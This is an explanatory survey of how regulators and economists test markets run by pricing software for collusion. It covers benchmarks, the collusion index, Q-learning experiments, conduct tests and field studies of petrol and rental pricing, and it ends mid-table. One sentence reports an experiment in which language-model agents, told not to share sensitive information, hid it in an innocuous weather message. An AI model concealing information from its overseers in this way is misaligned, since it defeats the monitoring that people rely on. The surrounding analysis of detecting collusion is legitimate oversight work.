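# Detecting collusion in markets run by software agents: price tests, concentration measures, graph analysis and anomaly detection

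## What collusion means when software sets prices, and what a test has to decide

Collusion is coordination among sellers that keeps prices above the level competition between them would produce. For most of its history, people coordinated through meetings and letters, and the law developed to catch them. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes the American approach as banning backroom deals, after which fair prices should follow. Software now sets many prices. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) cites a European Commission inquiry which found that most online retailers track their competitors' prices, and that two thirds of those retailers use automated software. Some pricing software follows rules that a person wrote, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a fixed amount down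 to a floor. Other programs learn from experience which prices are profitable, and sellers have begun to use language models to set prices too. All of these are pricing agents, meaning software that sets prices or places bids for a seller or a buyer.

High or closely matched prices among software agents may come from coordination, but they may also come from high costs that every seller faces, a data feed or forecast that the sellers share, or agents that have learned their market badly. A test for collusion has to tell these causes apart.

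### Two benchmarks

When two sellers offer similar but not identical products, a seller that lowers its price wins customers from its rival, and a few who would otherwise have bought nothing, but earns less on each sale. The competitive benchmark is the pair of prices at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. Economists call this the static Nash outcome. These prices can be well above cost, because a seller whose product some buyers prefer can charge a margin without cooperating with its rival. The monopoly benchmark is the pair of prices that a single owner of both products would choose to maximise their joint profit. Any price above the competitive benchmark is supracompetitive.

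Much of the research on pricing agents uses one small market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, took as their baseline. Demand follows the logit formula, in which the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, and $a = 2$ is product quality. The substitution parameter is $\mu = 0.25$, and buyers switch more readily when it is smaller. The appeal of buying nothing is $a_0 = 0$. Each unit costs $c = 1$ to supply, so a seller's profit per period is $(p-c)q$.

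A seller who maximises only its own profit sets a margin of $p - c = \mu/(1-q)$. With two identical sellers, the price is about 1.473. A single owner of both products loses a sale only when a customer buys neither, not when a customer switches between them, so the margin becomes $\mu/(1-2q)$ and the price rises to about 1.925. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

| Price charged by both | Share of customers, each | Profit, each | Collusion index |
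|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 |

### How a high price can hold without a message

If the two sellers competed only once, the monopoly price would not last. A seller whose rival charges 1.925 does best by charging about 1.66, which raises its own profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and cuts the rival's to 0.200. Both sellers can work this out, so both would undercut.

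When sellers set prices repeatedly, undercutting a high price can become unprofitable. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives a pricing rule under which each seller starts with a high price, keeps it as long as every seller has done so, and charges the competitive price from then on if anyone has ever gone below it. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period. Staying at the monopoly price is worth $0.337/(1-\delta)$, while undercutting once is worth $0.412 + 0.223\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. At $\delta = 0.95$ that is about 6.75 against 4.65, so a seller who expects the punishment keeps the monopoly price. The two options are worth the same near $\delta = 0.39$, in line with the threshold of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues report for this market.

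Sellers can do this without sending each other messages, as long as each sees the other's prices and expects the other to react to its own prices. The punishment can be a short period of low prices followed by a return to the old level, rather than a permanent price war, if the undercutter loses more in that period than it gained by undercutting.

Harrington defines collusion as this link between one seller's price today and its rivals' conduct tomorrow, and treats the high price as its result. He illustrates the difference with a government price floor. If sellers lobby for a floor and get it, their prices are above the competitive level, but the sellers are not rewarding or punishing each other.

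### The collusion index

To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers place observed profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\text{observed profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

At a price of 1.70 this is $(0.304-0.223)/(0.337-0.223)$, or roughly 0.7, although 1.70 lies midway between the two benchmark prices. Profit rises steeply as both sellers move above the competitive price and flattens near the monopoly price, so the first half of the price rise produces most of the profit gain. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) gives a value of 0.70 at the exact midpoint for the same reason.

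Some studies compute the index from prices instead of profits, which gives a price of 1.70 a score of 0.5. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a mean price-based index of 0.668 in this market, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. Two sellers who both held that price would score about 0.87 on the profit scale. Comparing 0.668 directly with a profit-based 0.85 would therefore make the first effect look weaker, when the two are nearly the same.

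A more serious difficulty is that calculating the index requires knowing the cost. Suppose an auditor sees both sellers charging 1.70 and believes that a unit costs 1. The auditor would calculate an index of 0.7. But if a unit actually costs 1.26, the margin formula gives a competitive price of 1.70, so the true index is zero. A researcher running a simulation sets the cost and therefore knows both benchmarks exactly, but an auditor of a real market has to estimate them, and any error in the estimates directly affects the verdict.

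### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

Economists and lawyers had worried for some years that pricing software could teach itself to collude before Calvano and colleagues showed it happening in a standard economic model. Their agents used Q-learning, a basic form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number for every combination of market situation and possible price. Each number estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the agent moves the number for the price it just charged towards the profit it received plus the discounted highest estimate for the new situation. Over time, it picks fewer prices at random and more often picks the one with the highest estimate.

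Two such agents sold in the market described above. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive benchmark to slightly above the monopoly one, and remembered only both prices from the previous period. Each agent's table therefore held 3,375 numbers, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The agents had no prior knowledge of demand, no channel for messages and no instruction to cooperate. The researchers tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 rates at which random exploration fades, with 1,000 sessions for each combination. They treated a session as finished once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods.

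The average collusion index was between 70% and 90% across that range of settings, and about 85% in the setting they examined most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 70% and 80%, depending on their size, and the random entry and exit of one competitor lowered it to below 60%, the largest drop among the disturbances they tried. None of these changes returned the market to the competitive benchmark.

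Much of the argument depends on two control conditions. An agent with no memory cannot punish, and an agent that cares only about current profit has no reason to fear punishment, so theory predicts competitive prices in both cases. The simulation results roughly matched this prediction. Memoryless agents earned only modest gains, and with the discount factor cut to 0.35 the index was 16%, of which rounding to the nearest available price could account for 12 points. Earlier work had failed this kind of check. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which agents without memory or foresight restricted output even more than agents with both. Those agents had no way to enforce collusion, so their restraint looks like a failure to learn the market.

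Calvano and colleagues concluded from the controls, and from how the agents reacted to forced price cuts, that the agents had learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs and found the high prices again, but argue that no threat of punishment sustains them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers lock in supracompetitive prices with strategies that contain no reward or punishment. Such sellers are not colluding under Harrington's definition, though their customers pay just as much as they would under collusion.

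These results may not fully carry over to real shops. With mid-range settings, the agents needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would take years even if a period lasted only minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle, and that firms could do much of the training offline. They also describe their market as highly stylised. It has two identical sellers with constant costs, and each sees every price the other sets.

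### Explicit and tacit collusion, and why the law separates them

Explicit collusion rests on an agreement or communication, while tacit collusion rests only on sellers' reactions to each other. Software can support either. Two online poster sellers in a 2016 UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) case had formed a conventional cartel, agreeing not to undercut each other on Amazon and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) places that case at one end of a range. The range continues with rivals who exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data hub, then agents whose predictable reactions to market events soften competition, and ends with autonomous systems that might reach coordinated prices without any human intending it.

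In the United States, liability depends on the dividing line. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. McKee (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in a case about casino-hotel pricing software, called these words "deceptively simple". As Harrington explains, courts have come to read them as requiring an agreement among competitors. Judges' definitions of an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds", describe a mutual understanding that tacit colluders could well have. But courts also consider how the sellers reached that understanding, and plaintiffs who persuade a court have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication.

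Harrington's earlier paper, *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, offers a reason why the standard had to take this form. Nobody can observe the strategy in a manager's head. The same high price might come from a reward-and-punishment scheme or from independent decisions, and communication is the best outside evidence of which it was. A pricing agent's strategy, however, is in its code, which an investigator could in principle examine.

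Economists start with the outcome, comparing prices and profits with the benchmarks, and then ask what conduct sustains it, because buyers lose the same amount whether or not the sellers communicated. Evidence that satisfies an economist can therefore leave a court without grounds to act. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disputes where Harrington draws the legal line, arguing that algorithmic tacit collusion already belongs to a category of tacit agreement because an identifiable mechanism makes the coordination possible and a court could order its removal. In a market investigation, the CMA may be able to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether there was an understanding, or whether it was tacit or explicit.

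A test may therefore address any of three questions: whether prices exceed the competitive benchmark, whether the sellers' reactions to each other keep prices above it, and whether anyone agreed to keep them there. A good answer to the first question does not answer the other two.

### The vocabulary of testing

A screen is a statistic that an agency uses to choose markets or firms for closer investigation. It does not prove collusion, and it is usually judged by its errors. For example, if an agency screens 200 markets, 20 of them collusive, the screen might miss 5 of the collusive markets and wrongly flag 18 of the 180 competitive ones.

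| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Share of collusive cases that the test flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of competitive cases that the test flags | 18 of 180, or 10% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are collusive | 20 of 200, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are collusive | 15 of 33, or 45% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random collusive case scores higher than a random competitive one | Depends on the scores behind the flags; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect |

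If the agency lowers the score at which it raises a flag, it catches more cartels (higher power) but also flags more honest sellers (a higher false-positive rate). AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all possible cut-offs. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less useful for deciding whom to investigate, since an agency has to pick one cut-off. Precision depends on the base rate of cartels as well as on the detector, so if cartels were rarer, a larger share of the same screen's flags would be false alarms.

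### What a detector may have access to

Eschenbaum and Meylahn sort the possibilities by how much an authority can see. At the low end, it has some or all of the price history. In between, it can query a finished pricing agent and record what the agent would charge in each situation. At the high end, it also has the full code and the training data.

Public prices are the easiest evidence to obtain but the least informative. They record only what happened, so they can't show how an agent would have reacted to an undercut that never occurred. In auctions and trading venues, an auditor may also know who placed each bid, and can then study which bidders face each other and which give way. Hiding names does not always remove this information. Nazzini and Henderson describe Alberta's wholesale electricity market, where the market monitor suspected firms of "tagging" their anonymous offers through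 patterns in the prices. A machine-learning model could identify the firm behind an offer with 86% average accuracy. After the monitor's report, the suppliers appeared to randomise their bids, but within three months the model's accuracy was back up to 82%.

A seller's own logs provide more information, since they can record the costs, sales and other data its agent acted on. Access to the agent itself allows experiments. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could subpoena pricing algorithms and run them in a simulated copy of the industry under investigation, which would be impossible with a human manager. They expect this to reduce the risk of condemning innocent firms. Firms have an interest in keeping their algorithms and data confidential, so how much an authority can see depends partly on lawmakers.

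When agents are built on language models, an auditor can also read the messages they exchange and any reasoning they write before setting a price. An auditor with access to the model can measure the numerical activity inside it as it produces that text. The text alone may mislead. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather.

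## How a competitive counterfactual price is built

To determine whether sellers charged too much, an auditor needs to estimate the price they would have charged under competition, which economists call a counterfactual price. The auditor can base the estimate on prices from another period or market, calculate it from a model of demand and costs, or simulate competing pricing agents and record the prices they set.

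### Comparing periods and markets

The easiest counterfactual to obtain is the price the same sellers charged before they adopted pricing software, or before the suspected coordination began. But costs and demand also change over time, and a simple before-and-after comparison blames the sellers for all of it. Difference in differences deals with this by subtracting the price change in a comparison market that the suspected conduct did not reach:

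$$\text{overcharge} = (P^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{after}}-P^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{before}})-(P^{\text{comparison}}_{\text{after}}-P^{\text{comparison}}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10 in two copies of the two-seller logit market. In the suspect market, the sellers also switch from competitive to monopoly pricing, and the price rises from 1.473 to 1.953. In the comparison market, the sellers keep competing, and the price rises from 1.473 to 1.563. Comparing the suspect market's prices before and after gives an overcharge of 0.48. Subtracting the comparison market's rise of 0.09 leaves 0.39, which is the true gap between monopoly and competitive prices at the new cost. Economists have used this design to study petrol stations and rental housing.

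The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that prices in the two markets would have risen or fallen by the same amount without the suspected conduct. An auditor can't check this directly, because nobody observes the suspect market without the conduct. If the two prices moved together in earlier years, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If sellers adopt the software when they expect demand to grow, the estimate counts price rises that would have happened anyway as an effect of the software. The comparison sellers may also compete with the suspect sellers for some of the same customers. They will then raise their own prices when the suspect sellers do, and the estimate will be too low.

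A comparison market that also runs on pricing software is worse. If its sellers adopt the software at about the same time and their prices rise too, subtracting that rise removes part of the effect. If they adopted it long ago and already coordinate, the comparison can overstate the overcharge. In the logit market, a cost increase of 0.10 raises the competitive price by 0.09 but the monopoly price by only 0.03, because at the higher price more buyers are close to giving up on both products. If both markets faced that cost increase, an auditor who compared a competitive market with a secretly coordinated one would find an overcharge of 0.06 in the competitive market.

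Even a clean estimate measures only how prices changed after an event. The change may not be due to collusion, since software that forecasts demand better could raise prices at busy times without any coordination.

### From demand to markups to costs

When no clean comparison exists, economists build the counterfactual from a model of the market. They first estimate how demand responds to price, meaning how many customers a seller loses when it raises its price and how many of those go to its rival. Estimates based only on prices and sales make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Sellers charge more for products that buyers like for reasons the data do not record, so high prices appear alongside high sales. Researchers correct for this with an instrument, a variable that affects the price but is unrelated to those unrecorded preferences.

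Using an instrument for price can greatly change the estimated competitive margin. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Firm Conduct*, estimated the demand for yogurt from 205,123 observations across 1,309 American stores. Without an instrument, a 1% price rise appeared to reduce a product's sales by about 1.3%. With transport costs as the instrument, the figure was 4.9%, rising to 6.3% when the model also allowed tastes to vary with income and age. For a seller with one product, the competitive margin as a share of price is one divided by this number, so the three estimates would imply margins of about 76%, 20% and 16%.

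The next step is to work out the markup that each kind of conduct implies. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, write the pricing condition with a weight $\kappa$ that a firm places on its rivals' profit. For two sellers with one product each, it is

$$q_1+(p_1-c_1)\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial p_1}+\kappa\,(p_2-c_2)\frac{\partial q_2}{\partial p_1}=0$$

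The first term is what seller 1 gains by charging its existing customers slightly more. The second is the profit it loses on customers who leave. The third is the profit that seller 2 makes on those who switch to it, which seller 1 ignores under own-profit pricing ($\kappa=0$) and counts in full under joint-profit pricing ($\kappa=1$). In the logit market with identical sellers, the condition simplifies to

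$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-(1+\kappa)\,q}$$

Setting $\kappa$ to 0 or 1 gives the two margin formulas from the previous section, $\mu/(1-q)$ and $\mu/(1-2q)$.

The auditor then subtracts the margin from the observed price to get the unit cost, a step economists call backing out the cost. Using demand and this cost, the auditor sets $\kappa$ to 0 and solves for the counterfactual prices, at which neither seller would gain by changing its price alone.

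### Why price and demand do not settle the matter

The cost in that calculation depends on the conduct the auditor assumed. Suppose an auditor sees both sellers charging 1.925, each with a share of 0.365, and knows demand exactly but not cost.

| Weight on rival's profit, $\kappa$ | Implied margin | Implied unit cost | Competitive price at that cost | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (competition) | 0.394 | 1.53 | 1.925 | 0 |
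| 0.5 | 0.552 | 1.37 | 1.796 | 0.13 |
| 1 (full collusion) | 0.925 | 1.00 | 1.473 | 0.45 |

Competition at a cost of 1.53 and full collusion at a cost of 1.00 fit these data equally well, as does every weight in between. Another thousand weeks of the same prices and shares would not show which is correct. Economists call this an identification problem.

Cost data would show whether a high price reflects high costs or collusion. If invoices put the cost of a unit near 1.00, competition cannot explain a price of 1.925. In practice, accounts tend to record average costs, while the formulas need the cost of supplying one more unit. Missing cost data is also a problem in audits of a seller's own pricing logs. Even rough limits on costs can help rule out a model. Duarte and colleagues considered one in which yogurt manufacturers colluded on wholesale prices, but they ruled it out before any formal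 test because it implied negative costs for 32% of observations.

Economists can also estimate markups from production data (a firm's inputs and output), without modelling its customers. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) points out that this should in principle give the same ratio of price to marginal cost as the demand method. Differences between the two estimates would help show what each method gets wrong, but researchers rarely compare them.

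### Using a rival's costs to tell the two apart

Without cost data, the auditor needs something that changes markups without changing the seller's cost. Backus and colleagues trace this idea to a 1982 paper by Timothy Bresnahan, who used rotations of demand, or changes in how strongly buyers react to price. Suppose a comparison website makes buyers quicker to leave an expensive seller. A perfectly competitive price equals cost, so it stays the same if unit cost is constant, while a monopolist's price changes because its margin depends on how readily buyers leave. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) confirms that, with such a rotation, only one combination of conduct and cost fits the data.

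In 2014 Steven Berry and Philip Haile showed that many other variables can serve this purpose. Duarte and colleagues list rivals' costs, the set of competing products, product characteristics and the make-up of the local population. In the logit market, a change in one rival's cost is enough. Suppose seller 2's unit cost rises by 0.10 and seller 1's stays the same.

| | Competition (starting cost 1.53) | Full collusion (starting cost 1.00) |
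|---|---|---|
| Both prices before | 1.925 | 1.925 |
| Seller 1's price after | 1.939 | 1.892 |
| Seller 2's price after | 1.994 | 1.992 |

Seller 2's new price is almost the same in both cases, so the auditor can learn very little from it. Seller 1's price rises slightly under competition, because its rival is now weaker, and falls under collusion, because the sellers want customers to buy the product that is now cheaper to supply.

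The backed-out costs show the same thing. If the sellers are colluding but the auditor assumes competition, the auditor will calculate that seller 1's cost fell from 1.53 to 1.45 just as seller 2's cost rose. Seller 1's cost didn't change, so the assumption of competition must be wrong. If the auditor assumes collusion instead, the calculated cost stays at 1.00.

### The conduct test

A conduct test applies this check to a whole data set and compares two models of conduct. For each model, the researcher subtracts the implied markups from prices and removes the part of the resulting cost that observable factors such as freight explain. What remains is the unexplained cost, which should have no correlation with the instruments if the model is right. Backus and colleagues measure the failure of model $m$ by

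$$Q_m=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\hat\omega_{m,i}\,\hat g_i\Big)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\hat\omega_{m,i}$ is the unexplained cost in observation $i$. The term $\hat g_i$ is the gap between the two models' markups that the instruments predict for that observation. The test statistic, which the econometricians Douglas Rivers and Quang Vuong developed, is the difference in failure divided by its sampling error:

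$$T=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(Q_1-Q_2)}{\hat\sigma}$$

A value below −1.96 favours model 1 and a value above 1.96 favours model 2. In between, the researcher cannot say which fits better.

Backus and colleagues tested whether cereal makers compete less hard because the same investment funds own shares in several of them. Four firms make about 85% of the cereal sold in the United States, and the researchers found that the effect could be large if it existed. Their data for 2007 to 2017 strongly favoured a model in which each firm maximises only its own profit over one in which it also considers its shareholders' stakes in rivals. They could reject any model in which 30% or more of the shareholders' common interest was reflected in prices. Below that level, markups are too close to those under own-profit pricing to distinguish, so the test would have missed weak coordination.

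The test compares two models and does not establish whether either is true. Duarte and colleagues show why comparing is more practical in their study of whether manufacturers or retailers set supermarket yogurt prices. They tested each of their four remaining models by itself and rejected all four, with statistics between 315 and 575 against a cut-off of 5.99. Every model of a real market is slightly wrong, and a large enough data set will expose the error. Duarte and colleagues liken the single-model test to proof beyond reasonable doubt and the comparison to a preponderance of the evidence.

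Under the lower standard, the winning model may only be less wrong than the loser. In one of their examples, firms compete by choosing quantities, but a researcher compares two wrong models, perfect competition and price competition. Instruments from rivals' costs favour perfect competition, while instruments from the firm's own product characteristics can favour price competition. They therefore recommend testing with each set of instruments separately, because pooling them would hide the conflict.

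### Weak instruments

An instrument that hardly moves markups cannot distinguish between two models. Duarte and colleagues show that the test statistic then no longer follows its usual distribution. With two to nine instruments, false rejections are not a serious problem, but the test may have little power. They measure instrument strength with an F-statistic and give cut-offs for it. For example, with two instruments in a typical setting, a value below 6.6 means the test would probably detect a real difference less than half the time, even in the best case.

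In the yogurt data, the results depended heavily on instrument strength. Using counts of own and rival products as instruments, with strength values of 100 or more, Duarte and colleagues rejected every model except the one in which manufacturers set retail prices. Using measures of how similar the products were, with strength values between 1.8 and 6.2, they rejected none of the four models. A researcher with only the second set could have truthfully reported that the data were consistent with all four models, but the finding would have been uninformative. Similarly, an antitrust authority's failure to reject competition with instruments this weak does not clear the firms of collusion.

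Some pricing rules make the conduct test uninformative. If a chain charges one national price, a change in a local rival's cost barely affects that price, so instruments built from local costs are useless. If a seller adds a fixed percentage to its cost, its markup does not respond to any valid instrument. Duarte and colleagues present both as general economic examples, but both also fit simple pricing agents. Even with excellent data, an auditor could be unable to run an informative conduct test on a market full of cost-plus software.

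### Errors in demand and cost

Errors in the demand estimate also carry over into a conduct test. In the earlier example, the sellers charge 1.70 at a true cost of 1.00, with a collusion index of about 0.7, and each has a share of 0.435. If the auditor knows the cost but sets the substitution parameter $\mu$ at 0.40 instead of its true value of 0.25, the auditor will calculate a competitive margin of 0.71 at that share. The observed margin is 0.70, so the auditor would conclude that the sellers are competing. The auditor would be assuming that a 1% price rise loses 2.4% of sales when it really loses 3.8%, a much smaller error than the yogurt researchers would have made without an instrument.

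Duarte and colleagues show that a test comparing models of conduct can still choose the right one when the demand model is wrong, provided the right model's predicted markups remain closer to the truth than the alternative's. *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) avoids estimating demand. A firm with several products considers all of them when it sets each price, and a colluding firm also considers its partners' products. The method therefore models prices twice, first using the characteristics of the firm's own products and then adding those of its suspected partners' products, and tests which version fits better. In simulations, it detected collusion about as well as, or better than, the full procedure with demand estimation.

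Applied to South Korea, the method indicated that car brands with the same parent company maximise profit jointly, while separate companies do not collude. The Korean competition authority had suspected instant-noodle makers of collusion, but the method found none, which agrees with court rulings. The paper recommends the method for preliminary diagnosis and warns that it can mislead where firms do not compete on price as the standard model assumes.

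Unobserved costs are harder to deal with, because the instrument has to be unrelated to them. A rival's delivery cost fails this requirement if diesel becomes more expensive for everyone and the auditor's data don't include the effect on the seller's own deliveries. The resulting price increase will then look like a change in markup.

Studies of the cereal industry suggest that estimates of coordination can be fragile. *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Nevo, 1998) notes that earlier researchers considered the industry a classic case of nearly collusive pricing, and separates its high margins into three parts, one of them due to product differentiation. *Estimating Industry Conduct in Differentiated Products Markets* (Michel and Weiergraeber, 2018) used rivals' promotions as instruments and found that price coordination intensified after a merger in 1993. A later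 version of that study, *Estimating Industry Conduct Using Promotion Data* (Michel, Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber, 2023), again found partial coordination before the merger but more competitive conduct after it. The conclusion about the merger reversed even though the industry, the merger and the type of instrument were the same.

### A static benchmark for sellers that learn

The competitive benchmark is static, so it ignores any effect of today's price on later profit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that research on algorithmic collusion uses this benchmark as its baseline. Real sellers may have stock that expires or customers they hope will return, and a learning agent may still be experimenting, so their prices can be above or below the benchmark without any coordination.

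The benchmark may also be impractical to compute. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, argue that finding every Nash outcome is feasible only in simplified market models, and that learning agents in realistic models rarely settle at one. They conclude that neither high profits nor a failure to reach the static benchmark is enough on its own to establish tacit collusion.

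Sellers can also reach high prices by mistake, as the title of *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) indicates. Suppose each seller in the logit market estimates its demand from past sales but leaves the rival's price out of its model, and the two prices have always moved together. When both prices rise, a seller loses only the customers who stop buying, since nobody gains by switching. Each seller therefore underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone, and the price that maximises its estimated profit is the monopoly price of 1.925. The margin matches the joint-profit formula exactly, although neither seller gave any weight to the other's profit, so an investigator cannot use backed-out markups to distinguish this error from an agreement.

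### Simulating competition between algorithms

If the sellers are learning algorithms, other learning algorithms may be a better benchmark than a static formula. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, asking what settings competing firms would choose for their software. Their market has two Q-learning agents, whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and no production costs, and the cheaper seller serves all the customers. Each firm chooses its agent's learning rate, rate of random exploration and discount factor from ten possible values each, which gives a thousand settings per firm and a million pairings. They ran every pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds.

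At one pair of settings, neither firm could earn more by changing its own. Both agents then explore at random about 28% of the time and give little weight to future profit, and the resulting prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The combinations with the highest joint profit pair an agent that learns fast, explores often and gives future profit a lot of weight with one that learns slowly, explores rarely and gives it little weight.

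Carissimo and colleagues propose using these simulations as a test. An auditor would generate price distributions from the competitive settings, from the jointly profitable ones and from agents whose exploration fades over time, then compare the real prices with each. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_p\,\big|F_{\text{observed}}(p)-F_{\text{simulated}}(p)\big|$$

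For example, if 80% of the simulated competitive prices are 3 or lower but only 30% of the observed ones are, $D$ is at least 0.5. The statistic uses the whole distribution, so it can detect a difference in noise even where average prices are equal. The standard cut-offs for $D$ are valid only for independent observations, but a learning agent's price depends on earlier prices, so an auditor who used them would probably raise too many false alarms. It would be safer to set the cut-off by simulating the competitive agents many times and recording how much $D$ varies between runs.

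A large gap does not establish collusion either. Under the proposed procedure, the auditor rejects the competitive-settings hypothesis when prices are steady, because agents with those settings keep experimenting with prices. But a shop that charges a constant price just above cost would also fail the test, and the paper lists ordinary competitive pricing among the possible explanations for noise-free prices.

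In the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the agents explored less and less over time. Carissimo and colleagues argue from their own results that no firm acting alone would choose this design, so the high prices would require the firms to coordinate their settings. They call this coordination algorithm orchestration and regard it as explicit collusion. Their argument depends on counting the profits an agent earns while it is still learning. A firm that trains its agent offline, as Calvano and colleagues suggested firms could, would not lose profits during that period.

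The accuracy of the simulated baseline depends on how closely the simulated agents match the real ones. Carissimo and colleagues name this as their greatest limitation, since they do not know which pricing algorithms companies use. An authority that obtained the sellers' code could run the simulations with the actual agents, but it would still need to estimate demand and costs to simulate the market.

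## Counterfactual tests on deployed pricing software: petrol, rents and shared vendors

Economists have tested deployed pricing software for collusion mainly in two markets, German petrol and American rental housing. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied the rental market in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* and know of only one earlier field study of algorithmic collusion, the German one. Neither team had the software's code, so both inferred its effect from prices, from sales or costs, and from which sellers used it.

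### German petrol stations

Petrol stations often change their prices several times a day, in cycles where prices jump and then gradually fall. Many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems to manage these changes. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effect on margins in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Their main result, quoted in Harrington's *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024), was that adoption raised margins only at stations with local rivals and, in markets with two or three stations, only if all of them adopted the software.

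The stations without a local rival act as a control group. Software can raise a station's margin by forecasting demand better or following wholesale costs more closely. A lone station could gain from both, but it has nobody to coordinate with. Margins did not rise at lone stations, so better forecasting by itself is a poor explanation for the rise elsewhere. Markets where only one of two rivals adopted the software provide a second check, because software that simply prices better should raise a station's margin whether or not its rival also adopts it.

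Neither comparison proves that the pricing agents learned to punish undercutting. The mistake described in the previous section, omitting the rival's price from the demand model, would also leave lone stations unaffected and could be worse when both rivals use similar software.

The researchers did not know when stations adopted the software, so they inferred it from structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. To find a break, an analyst can take a measure such as the number of price changes per day, split the station's history at every possible date, and pick the date where the averages before and after differ most. The largest of many differences will often be big by chance, so the analyst needs a stricter cut-off than for a single comparison.

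Mistakes in this step can distort the comparison between markets with one adopter and markets with two. Suppose both stations adopted in 100 two-station markets and margins rose, while only one station adopted in another 100 and margins stayed the same. If the break test misses one adopter in five, it will label 32 of the first 100 markets and 80 of the second 100 as having a single adopter. The average rise across these 112 markets is 29% of the true effect, so adoption by one station would wrongly appear to raise margins. A precise estimate near zero for single adopters is therefore some reassurance that the test missed few adopters. If the test instead mistakes a new manager's habits for software, the measured effect of joint adoption will be too small.

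Selective adoption is a problem here too. The comparison with lone stations does not remove it, because a new housing estate might raise margins at two nearby stations and also lead both to buy the software. Harrington reports that the German study addressed both this problem and the missing dates.

How long margins take to rise also helps distinguish learning agents from fixed pricing rules. A fixed rule affects margins as soon as a station switches it on, whereas learning agents take time to settle. A long delay after the last rival adopts the software would therefore fit learning better, although managers who are slow to trust the software would also cause a delay.

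### Rental software in the United States

RealPage, which makes software for property managers, sold a product called YieldStar that recommends a rent for each apartment. A rival product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), had a similar number of users until RealPage bought it in December 2017. Managers can reject the recommendations but reportedly accept 80 to 90% of them.

Calder-Wang and Kim identified the management companies that had adopted pricing software from archived conference surveys, vendors' press releases and social media, rather than inferring adoption from prices. They then matched these companies to yearly rents and occupancy for 2005 to 2019. In 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By then about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments used pricing software, including buildings run by each of the 20 largest management companies. Those apartments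 numbered 2.42 million, close to the 2.55 million implied by RealPage's own disclosures.

The data on managers records only who managed each building in 2019. If an adopting company took over a building in 2015, the study may count that building as an adopter years too early. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this blurs the difference between adopters and others and makes coordination harder to detect.

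They compare two explanations. Under responsive pricing, the software notices changes in demand sooner than a manager would. Under coordinated pricing, it recommends the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. The two predict different patterns:

| | Adopters against others in a downturn | Adopters against others in a recovery | Adopters where more neighbours use the software |
|---|---|---|---|
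| Responsive pricing | Lower rent, higher occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Rent and occupancy move in the same direction |
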